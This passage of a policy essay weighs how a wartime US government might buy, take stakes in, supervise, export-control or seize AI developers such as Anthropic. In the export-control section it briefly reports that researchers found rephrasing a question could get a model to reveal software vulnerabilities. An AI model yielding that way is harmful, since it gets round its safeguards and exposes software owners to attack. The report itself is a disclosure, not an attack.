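The price would also depend heavily on the valuation date. Anthropic's shares touched $73.85 on November 25 and were 65 percent higher on December 3. A court that valued the existing shares at the lower price would have awarded about $985 billion, about $645 billion less than at the higher one. Courts generally ignore changes in value that the takeover itself causes, but lawyers could argue for years about how much of a wartime fall in the share price came from the war and how much from the threat of seizure.

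A country in a major war could still raise the money. The Senate committee puts its bill at 3.22 percent of economic output, which implies an economy of about $33 trillion. Buying both Anthropic and OpenAI would take roughly a tenth of one year's output, well below the share that went to the military in 1944. The government could also borrow. At 4.5 percent interest, borrowing the full price of Anthropic would cost about $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of the Senate committee's bill, and the government would own a business with large revenues.

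That calculation works only if the business keeps its customers. If the government bought Anthropic to use all its computers for the war, it would still have to pay the company's computing bills, but without the sales reflected in the share price.

### Shares, vetoes and supervisors

A government can buy part of a company for much less, but it may not get much control. In August 2025 the US government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for 433.3 million new shares, just under 10 percent of the company. Financial Express' *Trump asked Intel for 10% of the company* reports that the money came from subsidies Congress had already set aside for chipmaking. The government shares in Intel's gains but cannot tell the company what to make. It got no seat on the board, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* points out, and it agreed to vote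 with Intel's directors on most matters.

President Trump has suggested he might do something similar with AI developers. In a TIME interview on September 28, 2026, he said he would not nationalize them, but when asked about taking shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that," as Stan reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) says such a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the subsidies behind the Intel stake came from a law about chips.

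A tenth of Anthropic's existing shares would cost the government about $163 billion, eighteen times what it paid for its Intel stake, unless the company gave them away. The founders could still outvote the government on most matters through their special share. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the top AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies*, by Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary, describes the purpose of the Sanders plan as sharing the gains from AI with the public, so it was not meant for wartime either.

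Owning shares could even make the government more reluctant to interfere. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) notes that a stake gives the government a financial reason to help the companies grow. If the military took computers away from paying customers, the government's shares would lose value.

A veto can give officials more power over a company than ordinary shares do, for less money. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received, at no cost, a "golden share" that lets it block certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving the headquarters abroad. With a similar share in an AI developer, officials could stop the company from selling its weights or moving a data center overseas, but they could not use the veto to make it start a military project.

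Government officials could also work inside the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they can see problems early but do not run the reactors. A resident official at an AI developer could check who had access to the model's weights and how much computing power went to military work. A board seat would give the government a vote, though the other directors could easily outvote its representative.

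The government went much further in September 2008, when a federal regulator took over the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It assumed the powers of their directors and shareholders and replaced both chief executives. Investors kept their shares but had no say in running the companies, and some spent more than a decade in court. Such an arrangement gives the government nearly everything that ownership would, but the takeover depended on a law written for those companies, and no such law covers AI developers.

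### The export controls of June 2026

The government can also control a company by forbidding it to do things. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic announced it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship at short notice.

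*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers. The researchers had reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities, and had taken this finding to the White House. Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that competing models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic, arguing that a model must be able to find vulnerabilities in order to write secure code.

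The restriction was temporary, but it shows how quickly officials can act without buying or seizing anything. They stopped Anthropic from selling its best models, and a developer would struggle to win compensation for such an order. But an export control does not make a company work for the military. Officials could put pressure on a developer in negotiations by offering to lift the control, but until they lifted it, American companies that use the models to find flaws in their own software would also lose access to them.

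Officials may not need a formal order. Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) quotes a November television interview in which Trump said the Justice Department had told the head of a major AI company to "get ready to go to jail," and that the person then changed course completely. Trump would not name the executive, and nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, the threat worked without a court having the chance to review it.

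### Gradual control or a single project

Some researchers expect such controls to accumulate, a process they call soft nationalization. They argue that the government can meet most of its security needs by combining reporting rules, supervisors, limits on customers and claims on computing capacity. It would then have little reason to take on the cost and legal trouble of full ownership. They also doubt that it could separate AI research at Google or Meta from the rest of those businesses without great damage. They therefore consider a single state project possible but unlikely.

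The Cairo Review largely agrees and calls the dispute over Fable 5 the first real test of the emerging system. Nobody had settled whether the developer, the cloud host or the government decides when a model is safe to release. The Cairo Review predicts that officials will gain new powers one crisis at a time, and warns that this may drive foreign customers to Chinese models that Washington can't switch off.

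The events of 2026 fit this prediction fairly well, but officials had time to experiment then and several developers to choose from. They might move much faster in the first month of a war with China.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that within a few years the government would combine the leading developers' work in a national project, because it would not leave such powerful technology to startups. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily and keep their shareholders, much as defense contractors do. He therefore disagrees with those who expect soft nationalization less about ownership than about whether the companies would come under one command.

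A single command could pool the computers of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to train a larger model than any of them could alone. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the three companies together used about 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI did. But a combined project would pursue fewer approaches, whereas the COVID-19 vaccine program backed several. If the military mainly wanted to use existing models, it could buy them from all three companies without a merger.

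In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over the two companies if investors abandon them. The companies' research would move to public laboratories under congressional supervision, and their computing would become a regulated utility. Schneier and Sanders think this would produce open models that serve the public instead of shareholders.

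After Anthropic's record share sale, Schneier and Sanders's condition does not currently hold. A war that cut off the supply of chips could bring it about, and the government could then buy the companies cheaply. But the military would want secrecy, not openness. Schneier and Sanders would also put researchers on civil service pay and let those who object leave, so the government could lose the people it needed most.

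Adam Thierer opposes all of these forms of control in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He treats both full government ownership and partial stakes as forms of AI socialism. He argues that competition between companies shows which ideas work, whereas a government that owned part of the industry would have to choose which firms and technologies to support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

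Thierer's argument is strongest where the government wants better models, since nobody knows beforehand which research will succeed. It applies less to a wartime government that wants immediate use of an existing model. He also groups together arrangements that give officials very different powers. A stake like the one in Intel leaves nearly every decision to the company, while the June export control took two products off the market without a change of ownership.

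### Does wealth invite control?

One argument is that the developers' resources make government control more likely. A rich company can afford to refuse a contract, which leaves a government at war without something it needs, and the government then resorts to force. In February 2026, Anthropic's commercial revenue helped it turn down the Pentagon's terms, which supports the first step of this argument.

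The rest of the argument is weaker. The NDRC could not compel companies to accept its patent terms, so when they refused, it changed the terms. Even later in the war, officials used seizure mostly to settle labor disputes. Today, a wealthy developer can voluntarily offer the government a great deal, and officials can pay the developer well.

A company's wealth also makes a takeover harder, because the government would owe more compensation and the company could afford lawyers to dispute the government's authority for years. Millions of people may own a public company's shares through pension and index funds, and they would have reason to complain to Congress if the government offered too little. The Paypers reports that Anthropic's listing was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Buying them out at an adequate price would turn their shares into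 cash and remove one of the current employees' main reasons to stay.

The government would be most likely to accept these costs if it had no good substitute for the company's model. Suppose only one model could reliably find weaknesses in the Chinese networks that guided missiles at American ships, and its developer refused to supply it. Seizing the model for a month could be worthwhile if it saved one aircraft carrier, even if the developer lost all its revenue for that month. The newest American carrier cost about $13 billion, and Anthropic's sales are nearly $7 billion a month. If another company had a similar model, the government could buy that one and avoid a dispute with the first.

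Urgency favors a quick seizure, but probably of much less than the whole company. Officials who needed the current model could demand a copy of the weights and enough computers to run it, and leave the rest of the business alone. That would reduce both the compensation and the number of researchers who resigned. The courts might allow this in a desperate war, as the judge in Chicago let the Army stay in Montgomery Ward's stores. But they stopped Truman during the Korean War, so a president without a law to rely on would be taking a real risk.

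A demand for faster research could cause a more serious conflict. When Anthropic went public in November, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe and under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). A government that believed China was about to overtake it might want to start a training run that the company considered too dangerous. It might replace managers who refused, but it would still depend on the researchers, many of whom might share Amodei's view.

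Secrecy could also lead to direct control, because secrets are hard to keep in a company with foreign customers, outside shareholders and many foreign staff. The atomic bomb project suggests that the government could own the facilities without owning the company. DuPont built and ran the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. After the war, Congress made producing fissionable material a government monopoly but let private contractors keep running the plants.

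An AI developer could similarly send a team to run its model in a government data center, under military secrecy rules, and keep its commercial business elsewhere. The administration's 2027 defense request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, close to the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026. Congress would have to approve the money, and construction would take time. If war came before construction was finished, a government that wanted a secret site of that size would have to take over one that it didn't own.
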